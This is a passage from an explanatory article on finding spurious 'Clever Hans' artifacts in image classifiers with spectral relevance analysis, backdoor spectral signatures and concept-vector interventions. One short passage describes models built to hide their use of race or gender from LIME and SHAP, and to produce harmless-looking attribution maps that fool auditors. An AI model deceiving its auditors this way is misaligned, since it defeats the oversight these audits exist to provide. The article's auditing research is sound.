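Without someone to read the eigengaps, another way of choosing the number of clusters is necessary. Anders, Marinč and colleagues avoided the choice in their 2019 preprint by running k-means 29 times on each class, with 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 30 clusters. They calculated the largest eigenvalue for each clustering and took the mean:

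τ = (λ₂ + λ₃ + … + λ₃₀) / 29

where λ_k is the largest eigenvalue for the clustering with k clusters. For all of ImageNet, this comes to 29,000 clusterings, which a computer can run without anyone watching.

Clusterings with more clusters tend to contribute more to the mean. Their clusters are smaller and tighter, so the within-cluster scatter falls and the ratio tends to rise, even if the extra clusters have no meaning. In the first example with eight images, the ratio is 10.4 for two clusters, but k-means with three clusters splits the group of six and raises it above 22. With four clusters, it exceeds 125. The four-cluster ratio contributes about four fifths of the mean of these three values.

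The effect should be much milder in a class of 1,300 images, where each of 30 clusters would still contain 43 images on average. But it is a reason to compare τ only between classes that were clustered over the same range of cluster counts. The comparison still works in the small example, because when the pair is moved closer, the ratios also rise with the number of clusters but stay at roughly a quarter of the original ones.

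### The ImageNet ranking

Anders, Marinč and colleagues calculated τ for the ImageNet classes from the maps of VGG-16. Their published ranking starts with these three classes and runs down to "sliding door":

| Class | τ |
|---|---|
| Laptop | 4.77 |
| Stethoscope | 1.28 |
| Book jacket | 1.14 |
| Sliding door | 0.41 |

"Laptop" is far ahead of the rest. Its lead over "stethoscope" is 3.49, about four times the distance from "stethoscope" to "sliding door".

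The cause was a set of nearly identical computer-rendered pictures of a laptop. A network processes nearly identical images in nearly the same way, so their attribution maps are also nearly identical, whatever the network relies on. These maps form a tight cluster far from the varied maps of ordinary laptop photographs.

The nearest-neighbour graph strengthens the effect. Each map links to its ten nearest neighbours, so in a group of eleven or more nearly identical maps, all of these links can stay within the group. Only one-sided links from outside maps can then connect the group to the rest of the class, and these have half the affinity of mutual links.

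The six-image graph from the explanation of spectral clustering shows how strongly such connections affect the score. It has two triangles of similar maps joined by one link. The best ratio for the two clusters is about 16 when that link has an affinity of 1 and about 48 when it has an affinity of 0.5. Without the link, all images in a triangle have the same position, so the within-cluster scatter is zero and the ratio has no upper limit.

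The laptop result therefore shows that the score can detect unusual groups, but it is weak evidence of Clever Hans behaviour. The rendered pictures do show laptops, and the classifier may recognise them by the screen and keyboard. The repetition is still a flaw in the dataset, though a different kind from a watermark, since a classifier learns less from repeated pictures than from the same number of different ones.

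A high τ shows that a model's attribution maps for a class fall into distinct groups, which often means that the model uses distinct strategies for that class. τ is calculated only from the positions of the maps, so it doesn't show whether a strategy is a fault. It would stay the same if the maps of tagged horses, which reflect a faulty strategy, swapped positions with those of horses photographed from the front. Anders, Marinč and colleagues therefore also checked the ranking by hand.

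A low score does not rule out dependence on an artifact either, because when the model uses the same strategy for every image in a class, there are no other attribution maps to separate from. If every horse photograph had the same tag, all of the predictions might depend on it while τ remained low. The score is most informative when only some images in a class contain an artifact.

τ also does not measure how much a prediction depends on the feature behind a cluster. Two groups of maps can separate cleanly because of a watermark that receives a modest but consistent share of the relevance, while the object still provides most of the evidence. Removing the watermark might then change few predictions. Measuring that dependence requires editing the images and running the classifier again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag.

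### Scores for single clusters and for deeper layers

The December 2019 preprint introduced τ and the ranking of classes, and also presented the Gromov-Wasserstein distance as a contribution. In the revised version, dated December 2020 and published in *Information Fusion* in 2022, Anders, Weber and colleagues no longer list that distance among their main contributions. They put more weight on correcting a trained model, with a family of methods they call Class Artifact Compensation.

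Both versions have the same preprint number, so a citation dated 2019 may refer to either. The ranking with "laptop" at 4.77 and the range of 2 to 30 clusters both come from the first version. τ depends on that range, so its values are not interchangeable with scores from another set of clusterings.

A high τ selects a class but doesn't show which of up to 30 clusters caused the score. In the revised version, Anders, Weber and colleagues therefore used a leave-one-cluster-out analysis. They scored how well each cluster separates from the rest of the class and ranked the clusters by that score.

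A cluster can be compact and still do badly in such a ranking. Suppose a class has six images around 0, with the same positions as before, a pair at 0.4 and 0.6, and another pair at 0.9 and 1.1. Comparing each group with all the other images gives these ratios:

| Cluster set against the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Pair around 1 | 1.1 |
| Six images around 0 | 0.9 |
| Pair around 0.5 | 0.03 |

The pair around 0.5 is as compact as the pair around 1, but it has other images on both sides, so its mean is close to the mean of the rest. With 32 numbers per image, the pair may stand out in another direction. But the example shows why a cluster's rank depends on how all the images are arranged, and why the top-ranked cluster may not be the artifact.

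Anders, Weber and colleagues also calculated separability from relevance inside the network, by stopping layer-wise relevance propagation before it reaches the pixels. The ratio J(w) does not change if all positions are multiplied by the same number, so a layer doesn't score higher just because its relevance values are larger. The classes "laptop" and "mountain bike" separated best at the input, while "swimming trunks" separated best at an intermediate layer.

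The pictures in the "laptop" class are nearly identical, which explains its result well. Relevance falls on the same pixels in each one, and pixel maps preserve this agreement completely.

A deeper layer is more likely to help with a feature whose position or appearance varies between images. VGG-16's convolutional layers reduce the image to a 7 by 7 grid, which tolerates small shifts but loses detail, just as shrinking the relevance maps does. Units at that depth also respond to combinations of shapes and textures instead of single pixels, so the same feature in two different colours may produce similar relevance.

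Delzer and Bender note that the most suitable layer depends heavily on both the image property and the network's architecture, and that earlier layers represent some properties better than deeper ones. Someone looking for unknown artifacts doesn't yet know the property, so they can't use it to choose a layer. It is safer to calculate τ at several layers and look at the classes that rank highly at any of them, though this requires more computation and leaves more clusters to inspect.

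"Swimming trunks" shows how both choices can affect the search. Its groups were less distinct at the input than deeper in the network, so a ranking based only on pixel maps would have understated how well they separate. Even at the intermediate layer, the suspicious cluster came only third in the leave-one-cluster-out ranking, so a person who opened just the most separable cluster would have missed it.

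## How reliably the method finds artifacts

To measure how often τ and its underlying clusters mislead a search, researchers need to know which images or classes actually contain an artifact. They have either planted artifacts themselves or judged by inspecting the images.

### A grey patch on aeroplanes

Before testing SpRAy, Anders and colleagues checked whether a simpler method that needs no attribution maps could find artifacts. In the revised version of their ImageNet study, they trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels in two ways. To create an artifact, they put it on 25% of the aeroplane images and left the labels alone. To create a backdoor, they put it on 10% of all images and changed the label of each to "aeroplane". They then used spectral signatures to search for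 the patched images.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed this method to remove backdoors from training data. Like SpRAy, it relies on eigenvectors, but it uses the network's activations instead of attribution maps. It treats each class separately:

1. Train the network and record the activations h_i of every image i in one of the later layers.
2. Subtract the class average, h̄.
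3. Find the direction v in which the activations vary most.
4. Give each image the outlier score s_i = ((h_i − h̄) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train the network again. The number removed is one and a half times the largest number of poisoned images expected.

In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, as few as 250 poisoned images made a network misclassify more than 90% of test images with the trigger. After the removal step, a retrained network misclassified these images at a rate within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. The same score failed on raw pixels because the trigger is too small a part of the picture, but training amplifies the trigger's signal. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a recent method for removing backdoors, still uses this score but does not square it.

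An invented example shows why the method suits backdoors. Suppose the activations of the aeroplane class consist of two uncorrelated numbers. The first depends on the background and has a variance of 4. The second responds to the patch and has a variance of 1 within both the patched and the unpatched images. If a share ε of the class has the patch, and the patch raises the second number by d, the variance of the second number over the whole class is 1 + ε(1 − ε)d².

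| Share with patch | Shift d | Variance of the second number | Direction of most variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 4.24 | Patch |
| 25% | 2 | 1.75 | Background |

In the first row, the average outlier score is about 30 for patched images and 1.4 for the others. In the second row, the score measures how unusual an image's background is. Patched aeroplanes have the same backgrounds as other aeroplanes, so the AUC for finding them is 0.5.

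The results for the real networks fit this pattern. The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor and only slightly above 0.5 for the artifact. Anders and colleagues attribute the difference to the aeroplane itself, which the network can also use to predict the label.

A common patch should be easier to find than a rare one that shifts the activations equally far, so rarity cannot explain the failure. Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates two groups if the squared distance between the groups' average activations is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the fraction of the class with the artifact and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The required distance is about 11σ for a trigger on 5% of a class and about 5σ for a patch on 25%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller distances may also work.

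The contrast between the two AUCs still calls for some caution. Both networks were weak, with accuracies of 49.1% and 46.6% on clean validation images, while the network that Tran and colleagues used reached 92–93%. The conditions also differed in the number of patched images as well as the labels, since 10% of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 images and a quarter of the aeroplanes is only 1,250. Most importantly, Anders and colleagues do not report checking whether the first network used the patch, and if it did not, there was no Clever Hans behaviour for the method to find.

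They did not run SpRAy on these images either, so the experiment shows that a method designed for backdoors can miss an artifact, but not that SpRAy would have caught it. It might have, because, as Anders and colleagues point out, the Fisher analysis behind τ also accounts for variation within groups, so strong variation in the background need not hide the patch. This helps only if the clustering has already put most of the patched images together.

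### Coloured digits

Anders and colleagues tested whether SpRAy could find a planted artifact in MNIST, a dataset of small images of white handwritten digits on black. For each of the ten digits, they made a separate dataset in which they coloured 20% of that digit's images and left all other images white. They trained one network on each dataset. To measure how far a network relied on the colour, they coloured every image in the validation set and recorded the network's predictions. A network that ignores colour should keep the 98–99% accuracy it has on white digits, but one that has learned to classify any coloured digit as a 3 will do so for the whole validation set.

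For each network, they linked every attribution map of the affected digit to its four nearest neighbours, kept two eigenvectors, split the maps into two clusters and calculated τ from that single split.

| Digit | τ | Predictions on coloured images |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, 7, 9 | High | Accuracy below 30%, with a strong tendency towards the affected digit |
| 2, 4 | Low | Little or no tendency towards the affected digit |
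| 1 | High | Comparatively little confusion |
| 8 | Close to 0 | A fairly strong tendency towards 8 |

The score and the network's behaviour agreed for seven digits and disagreed for 1 and 8. (Digit 5 was not among the six with a high score, but Anders and colleagues do not discuss it separately.)

The share of images that a network assigns to the affected digit is a better measure of reliance on the artifact here than accuracy alone. Nearly all the training digits were white, so colour is unfamiliar and can cause errors of any kind. Every network did worse on coloured digits than on white ones, including the network for digit 2, whose mistakes did not concentrate on 2.

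Anders and colleagues do not explain the two mismatches individually, but how τ works suggests possible reasons. For digit 1, the colour may have changed the maps without deciding many predictions. A white stroke has a non-zero value in all three colour channels and a pure red one in only one, and the basic LRP formula gives no relevance to zeros. Since the analysis kept the channels separate, white and coloured digits could produce different maps even in a network that treats them alike. Handwritten ones are simple strokes that vary little, so a small difference may be enough to split them. Colour may still have decided few predictions because, on a coloured 8 for example, any extra support for "1" would have to outweigh the evidence of two loops.

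Digit 8 is the more worrying case, because the network relied on the colour and τ did not reveal it. One possible reason is that the analysis kept only two eigenvectors. In a connected graph, the first reflects only how many links each map has, so only the second can describe the groups. If the maps of eights differ more by slant or thickness than by colour, the second eigenvector will reflect those differences, and the analysis will have discarded the eigenvector that separates the colours.

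The same artifact on the same share of a class can have very different effects. In a later experiment with networks trained in this way, some lost little accuracy on fully coloured images and others fell to 10%, the accuracy of a network that predicts the same digit every time. The two mismatches may therefore reflect the ten particular training runs as much as the shapes of 1 and 8.

### Screening ImageNet classes by hand

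The artifacts in ImageNet were not added deliberately, so people had to inspect the classes to test the ranking. Anders and colleagues screened the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. They decided whether each class contained a candidate for Clever Hans behaviour, based on ImageNet's description of the class and their "subjective human understanding" of the images. Within each set, they calculated how well τ ranked the classes with a candidate above those without one.

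They describe the AUC as high for the top 20 and essentially random for the other two sets. From this they conclude that a large τ is an excellent indicator of Clever Hans behaviour, but a small τ does not rule it out.

The second conclusion is sound. An AUC compares affected classes with unaffected ones, so it can be computed only for a set that contains both. The bottom 20 have an AUC, which is enough to show that at least one of them contained a candidate.

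The first conclusion depends on how many of the top 20 classes had an artifact, which the AUC does not measure. The AUC would be 1 if only one class had an artifact and it ranked first, but also if 19 had one and the only clean class ranked last. Someone who inspected the top 20 would find one affected class in the first case and 19 in the second. If 15 of the top 20 classes and 2 of the bottom 20 had an artifact, τ would be very useful for choosing classes to inspect, even if it ranked them no better than chance within each set. The bottom classes also have similar scores, which leaves very little to rank. In the 2019 version of the ranking, the last seven classes scored between 0.41 and 0.44.

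Of the three AUCs, only the one for the random classes estimates how well τ ranks ImageNet as a whole, and it was close to chance. This is only weak evidence against τ as a general ranking, because few of these classes had artifacts. If 5 of the 63 classes had one, for example, a random ranking would produce an AUC between about 0.23 and 0.77 in 95% of samples, so a moderately good score could easily look random.

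The random classes could also show how many classes with artifacts a search of the top 20 misses. If 6 of the 63 had an artifact, the best estimate would be that about 95 of all 1,000 classes have one, and the top 20 could include at most 20 of those. Anders and colleagues report AUCs instead of these counts. They also do not say whether the people judging the classes knew the scores. Someone who expects to find an artifact in a high-scoring class may look harder or accept a weaker candidate.

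### Recovering known groups

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in 2026 as part of a comparison of methods for correcting biased networks. Most of these methods need to know which training images contain the spurious feature. In practice nobody has such labels, so Delzer and Bender produced them with SpRAy and compared them with the truth. They used five datasets, each with two classes:

| Dataset | Question for the network | Spurious feature |
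|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

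The researchers used the follicle images unchanged. For each of the other datasets, they built two versions with 500 training and validation images per class. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature appears in 2% of one class and 98% of the other. In the asymmetric version, it appears in half of one class and 2% of the other. The smallest groups therefore contain only ten images.

The networks had clearly learned the shortcuts. On symmetric Squares, the network correctly classified only 1.8% of test images in its worst group, where the background pointed to the wrong class. This test therefore had shortcuts for the method to find, which was uncertain in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

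To label images by cluster, Delzer and Bender computed relevance at several layers with a variant of LRP, ran the spectral step and tried four clustering algorithms, including k-means. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. Plotting the images with t-SNE and UMAP and drawing cluster boundaries by hand worked better. They then judged whether each cluster reflected the spurious feature and labeled all its images accordingly.

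Their published percentages make it possible to work out how many of the ten images in each small group SpRAy found, and how many other images it wrongly added to them:

| Dataset and version | Found, of ten | Wrongly added |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, first class | 10 | 0 |
| Squares, symmetric, second class | 9 | 2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 | 0 |
| Smiling, symmetric, first class | 6 | 24 |
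| Smiling, symmetric, second class | 7 | 5 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, first class | No usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, second class | 8 | 3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 9 | 2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | No usable labels | – |
| Blond, both versions | No usable labels | – |

Label accuracy was lowest, at 20%, for the first class of symmetric Smiling. Only 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy placed in the minority group belonged there, though the group had only 10 true members to find. Such a cluster might be good enough for discovering that a watermark matters, but it is a bad basis for correcting the network because most of its images don't belong in it.

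The result surprised Delzer and Bender, given SpRAy's success with the horse tag. A possible explanation is that every face in this dataset has the watermark, with only its opacity varying along a continuous scale, while the horse photographs either had a tag or did not.

Gender was too complex for the method, because a network can infer it from hair, beard, chin, eyebrows and make-up, and the combination varies between images. Ten faces may not have enough in common for their attribution maps to form a group.

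Small groups explain only part of SpRAy's errors. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, SpRAy labelled only about two thirds of the images correctly in the class with 250 images from each hospital, but it found nine of the ten minority images in the other class. The colour cast is a simple feature, but it is often subtle and covers the whole image.

Some of the failures would have been interesting finds in a real search. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images partly covered by a black bar, all from one class, so the bar was an artifact that nobody had planted. In CelebA Blond, the images often grouped by background colour. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features and did not test whether the networks relied on them, so they counted the clusters only as obstacles to finding hospital and gender.

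The best settings also varied by dataset. For Squares, an intermediate layer separated the groups better than the last layer before the output, while the other datasets mostly needed one of the last two layers. Attribution maps that looked clear to a person did not reliably produce good clusters, and on Squares, rather poor-looking maps produced excellent clusters. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone unaware of the spurious feature could have found the same settings.

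Corrections were usually less effective with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. One correction method raised the average accuracy over the four groups of follicle images from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's. There were exceptions, such as symmetric Squares, where the same method did better with SpRAy's labels. This was probably chance, because Delzer and Bender chose the settings using validation sets with only two images in each small group.

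These results raise a concern about τ, because it depends on k-means, one of the algorithms that failed here. They do not measure how well τ ranks classes, since Delzer and Bender labelled images and never used the score. The setting also differs from that of a typical ImageNet watermark. In half of the symmetric classes, 98% of the images share the feature that the network relies on, and the small group consists of the images that lack it. SpRAy was built for the opposite case, where a minority of images carries the artifact.

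### Can a map reveal an artifact that nobody suspects?

A more general objection is that attribution maps may not help someone who doesn't know what to look for. The people who found the horse tag could recognise it as a copyright notice once they saw it highlighted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this objection in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

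The experiments used networks trained on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. One chosen class in each dataset was tied to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as biased if adding this signal to images of other classes changed the prediction to the chosen class more than 85% of the time. A normal network had to stay below 10% for all three signals. Maps were compared with a similarity index that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 were treated as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity.

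For the tag, three methods based on gradients (which measure how sensitive the class score is to each pixel) gave similar results. A fourth, guided backpropagation, behaved differently:

| Maps compared | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Biased and normal network on untagged images | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
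| Biased and normal network on tagged images | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

The maps highlight a tag that the network uses (first row), but they also highlight a tag that the network ignores (last row). For dogs, the plain gradient maps resembled the ideal tag map slightly more in the normal network (0.76) than in the biased one (0.71), so someone who trusted these maps would raise a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

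Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw gradient maps. Others saw scores for named concepts, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. The researchers told half of the groups about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed. For the biased network, the median answers were:

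| Shown to participants | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people more hesitant than predictions alone did, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores tended to reject the network, and concept scores require someone to name the concept first.

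Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. They made artificial maps that either gave a perfect explanation or consisted of pure noise. The perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965 on the measure in the first row of the table above, and 0.991 and 0.996 on the measure in the second row. Both measures barely distinguish a perfect explanation from noise, so they can't show whether a method works.

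Their alternative replaces the human observer with a classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal networks on images of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind to predict which kind a map came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining networks, where chance is 50%. It was 80% for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image. On images of the affected class without the artifact, it was between 84% and 90%. The maps therefore contained traces of the bias even when the artifact was absent, often in a form that people cannot see.

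This answers only part of the objection. The maps contain the information, but the classifier had to be trained on 140 networks of known type to extract it. Someone auditing a dataset usually has one network and no labelled examples of bias.

SpRAy avoids some of these difficulties because it needs no normal network for comparison and its maps include those of the affected images, computed for the true class. Adebayo and colleagues say that, under these conditions, attribution maps can confirm reliance on a visible signal. Their comparison on untagged images simulates an auditor who never sees a tagged image, but a search of the whole training set would include the tagged images.

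The false alarms are harder to dismiss. If maps highlight tags that a network ignores, SpRAy will form clusters around harmless tags. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP. One LRP result is encouraging, because the deep network that ignored the horse tag produced no tag clusters, but one class is not much evidence. The study with 200 participants also leaves open whether people would do better with groups of similar maps than with individual ones. Twenty photographs with the same highlighted corner are easier to interpret than one, but grouping may help less with background blur, which is not confined to a corner.

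### Distorted and manipulated maps

Attackers can fool some attribution methods. LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular, hide parts of an image and measure how the prediction changes. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe this going wrong even without an attacker. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of a brain scan, a network that had correctly detected a tumour predicted "healthy" instead, although the tumour was still visible. The blacked-out image looked unlike anything in the training data, and importance scores calculated from such predictions are unreliable.

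A dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness. If masked images are easy to distinguish from real ones, a model can use a forbidden feature on real images and ignore it on masked ones. Sridhar and colleagues cite earlier work on models that hide their use of race or gender in this way. To address the accidental distortion, they leave the model unchanged and fit a linear correction to its outputs, so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the prediction for the original. On the brain scans, this improved the explanations from both LIME and SHAP, but they did not test it against a model designed to deceive.

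LRP hides no part of the image, so this trick does not work on it. However, whoever trains a network can also train it to produce harmless-looking LRP maps. This hardly matters for a search through ImageNet, because the auditor can choose or train the network and has no reason to deceive themselves. It matters much more for a finished model from an untrusted supplier, where clean maps are weak evidence that the model does not rely on artifacts.

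## Testing a suspected artifact by adding and removing it

A cluster of similar attribution maps only suggests what a network relies on, because the images in it often share several properties. In ImageNet's class "stole", for example, the maps for one group of photographs highlight their digitally rounded white corners. But Anders and colleagues point out that all of these photographs also show the same person in the same blue stole. Comparing the network's outputs for this group with its outputs for other stoles would not show which of these properties matters.

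An intervention changes one property of an image and keeps the rest the same. If the network uses rounded corners as evidence for the class "stole", then adding them to a photograph of a teapot should raise the predicted probability of "stole", even though the photograph shows neither a stole nor anyone wearing one.

### Rank, probability and sensitivity

The network converts its 1,000 class scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

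p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

where f_c is the score for class c and the sum runs over all classes. Two measures follow from this. The change in class rank is the number of places a class moves when all classes are ordered by score, with the prediction in first place. The change in class probability is p_c after the edit minus p_c before it. Both are averages over many images.

Changes in probability and rank can differ widely. Suppose a network gives "teapot" a probability of 0.95. The other 999 classes share the remaining 0.05, so they average about 0.00005 each, and many are nearly tied. If an edit raises "stole" from 0.00005 to 0.00045, it may overtake hundreds of classes, but the prediction is still "teapot". Near the top of the ranking, a class that goes from 0.45 to 0.55 may gain only one place, but this changes the prediction.

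In the revised version of their study, Anders and colleagues give a general formula for sensitivity to an artifact:

S = (1/n) Σ ‖f(h(x)) − f(x)‖

Here x runs over n images without the artifact, h is a function that adds it, and f is the network's output. The double bars stand for the size of the change. For a watermark, h blends each pixel with the watermark's colour z at an opacity a:

h(x) = (1 − a) · x + a · z

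A dark pixel with a brightness of 0.2 under a half-transparent white watermark becomes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6.

The same formula works for removal if the images contain the artifact and the function takes it out. But removing an artifact is usually harder than adding one. An opaque watermark, for example, destroys the pixels underneath, so anyone who removes it has to guess what was there.

S has no sign, so if f contains all 1,000 scores, S is large whenever the output changes a lot, even if the suspected class loses support. S is therefore useful for testing whether an artifact affects the output at all, while the changes in rank and probability show whether the artifact supports a particular class.

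Adding an artifact to images of other classes tests whether it can produce the prediction without the class object, while removing it from images of the class tests whether the network can still make the prediction without it. A network that recognises both a horse and its copyright tag might still classify the horse correctly when the tag is removed, but also classify a car as a horse when the tag is added.

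### Jigsaw patterns, rounded corners and a grey border

In their 2019 preprint, Anders and colleagues applied both tests to artifacts that they had found in ImageNet by clustering the maps of VGG-16. These results show how differently the artifacts behaved:

| Artifact | Edit | Effect on the class |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw pattern | Added to 2,000 images of other classes | Probability of "jigsaw puzzle" up by 0.95 |
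| Jigsaw pattern | Removed from 44 images | Probability of "jigsaw puzzle" down by 0.93 |
| Rounded corners | Added to other images | "Stole" up 58 ranks, probability up by 0.0004 |
| Grey border | Added to other images | "Mountain bike" down 101 ranks |

The jigsaw pattern is a digital overlay that makes an ordinary photograph look as if it were cut into puzzle pieces. It has several variants, each nearly identical from image to image. Since no probability can rise by more than 1, an average rise of 0.95 means that the probability rose by more than 0.5 in at least about 90% of the images, so the network classified nearly all of them as jigsaw puzzles. By the same reasoning, the probability fell by more than 0.5 in at least 38 of the 44 images without the pattern.

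This is very strong evidence that the network relies on the pattern, but weaker evidence of a fault. One of the affected photographs shows two ladybirds, so the network is right to stop calling it a jigsaw puzzle once the overlay is removed. A person might also describe a teapot covered in puzzle lines as a jigsaw puzzle. However, the same few templates recur, which is suspicious because a network could memorise their exact lines without learning what puzzles look like in general. A test with a differently cut pattern would help to distinguish memorisation from more general learning.

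The validation set also contains jigsaw images with these patterns, so validation accuracy would not reveal that a model had memorised them, just as accuracy on the PASCAL VOC test set did not reveal reliance on the horse tag.

The source of the images in the removal test is less clear. Anders and colleagues describe them as validation images, but removing three patterns from 44 different images each would take 132 images, and the class has only 50 in the validation set. Either some images came from elsewhere or the three sets overlap. This uncertainty matters little here because the effect, 0.93, is large.

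Rounded corners have a much weaker effect on the network's output. They move "stole" above other unlikely classes, but its probability stays low, so they do not meet the definition of a harmful spurious feature. They could still change the prediction in a close case, such as a photograph for which the network gives "stole" and "cloak" about the same probability. A small average effect can also include a few large ones. Over 2,000 images, a mean rise of 0.0004 could come from one image that rose by 0.8 and 1,999 that did not change. Reporting how many predictions changed would help distinguish a few large effects from small effects across many images.

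Adding the grey border lowered the rank of "mountain bike", even though the attribution maps show the border supporting that class. Anders and colleagues explain that other classes also contain images with similar borders. Rank is relative, so a class can fall even if its own score rises. For example, if the border raised the "mountain bike" score from 2 to 3 and 101 other scores from 1.5 to 3.5, those 101 classes would overtake "mountain bike". An attribution map of the "mountain bike" score can't reveal this because it doesn't show how much the border supports other classes.

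The fall in rank therefore shows that the border alone is not enough to make an arbitrary picture look like a mountain bike to the network, but the network may still use the border when the picture contains a bicycle. Adding the border to unaffected mountain bike photographs and recording the score rather than the rank would be a better test of that.

Anders and colleagues also computed maps for VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 on selected images with the jigsaw pattern, the rounded corners and watermarks from two other classes. Both networks used the same features to support their predictions. This suggests that the cause lies in the networks' shared training data, although the maps are not intervention tests.

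### Artifacts that cannot be pasted

Some photographs in the class "stole" show the garment on a wooden mannequin, and the network uses the mannequin's head to recognize the class. The head appears at different angles and positions, so pasting one example of it into other images tests only that example. The bare upper bodies in the class "swimming trunks" vary even more.

For such features, Anders and colleagues edited the network's internal activations instead of the image. They collected images from the class, some with the feature and some without, recorded their activations at one layer, and fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV), v, which points from activations without the feature towards those with it.

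If a is the activation of an image, the product a · v measures how far the image lies in that direction. An edit can replace this amount with the amount for a reference point z:

h(a) = a + (z · v − a · v) v

Adding the feature uses the average activation of images that have it as z, and removing it uses the average activation of images that don't.

Suppose a layer has two units, the feature's direction v is (0.6, 0.8), and the image's activation a is (2, 1). Then a · v is 2. If images with mannequin heads average 5 in this direction, adding the feature moves the activation by 3v, to (3.8, 3.4). The rest of the network then processes the changed activation as usual. A class score that depends on the first unit but not the second would change, while one that depends only on 4 times the first unit minus 3 times the second would stay the same.

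For the mannequin head, Anders and colleagues added the CAV to the activations of images from 100 classes. They scaled each image's class scores to between −1 and 1 by dividing them by the largest absolute score. At one intermediate layer, the average score for the true class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. Adding the CAV clearly shifts the scores towards "stole", but this alone does not show that the CAV represents a mannequin head.

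They then applied a correction called Projective Class Artifact Compensation, which sets the amount of v in every activation to the average for clean images. The scores returned almost to their original values, at 0.87 for the true class and 0.11 for "stole". This second result is circular. If a test adds any amount c of v to an activation, the correction discards the old amount of v along with c and gives the same result as it would for the original activation:

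h(a + c v) = h(a)

The equation holds for every vector of length 1, including a random one. The correction can therefore undo the test perfectly even if v has nothing to do with the artifact.

An experiment on photographs of skin lesions illustrates the problem. The suspected artifact was a coloured band-aid, which appears only in photographs of harmless moles. Adding the CAV at an intermediate layer raised the average probability for the mole class from 0.51 to 0.94, as it should if the network associates band-aids with moles. Adding the CAV at the input layer lowered it to 0.00, so the vector evidently did not represent evidence for moles. The correction still brought the probability back to 0.54.

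Anders and colleagues recognised this limitation and checked what each vector represents. They computed attribution maps for the linear classifier behind each CAV to show where in an image it detects the feature. For the mannequin, the classifier at an earlier layer responded to both the head and the stole, while the one at a deeper layer responded almost only to the head.

The rounded corners were harder to isolate. At the deeper layer, the correction mainly reduced the relevance of the blue stole, while the relevance of the corners increased. The examples always contained both, so the linear classifier could not learn to separate them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* notes a related weakness of the usual method, which fits each CAV independently of all other concepts, so nothing in the fitting separates correlated ones.

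A CAV can point the wrong way even when the examples are well chosen. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain that the direction that best separates two groups may not be the direction in which they differ. Suppose an artifact raises the first of two activations by 1 and does not affect the second, but background variation makes the two rise and fall together, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The artifact's true direction is (1, 0), but the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting some of the second activation cancels much of the background variation. The artifact would not affect a class score that increases with only the second activation, but that score would fall along the classifier's direction, wrongly suggesting that the artifact lowers it.

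In this example, the difference between the two groups' average activations gives the true direction. Pahde and colleagues recommend this simpler vector for measuring sensitivity. In controlled experiments, they inserted artifacts into images and compared the resulting change in activations with each type of CAV. The simpler vector matched the change better at every convolutional layer of VGG-16.

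They also avoided the circular test by editing images to evaluate their corrections. In one case, they planted timestamps in 1% of the melanoma photographs used for training, and a VGG-16 network placed 62% of its relevance on the timestamp. A correction based on a standard linear classifier lowered that share only to 55%, while one based on the difference in averages lowered it to 26%. A test that added and removed the same vector would not have revealed this gap.

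### Retraining without the shortcut

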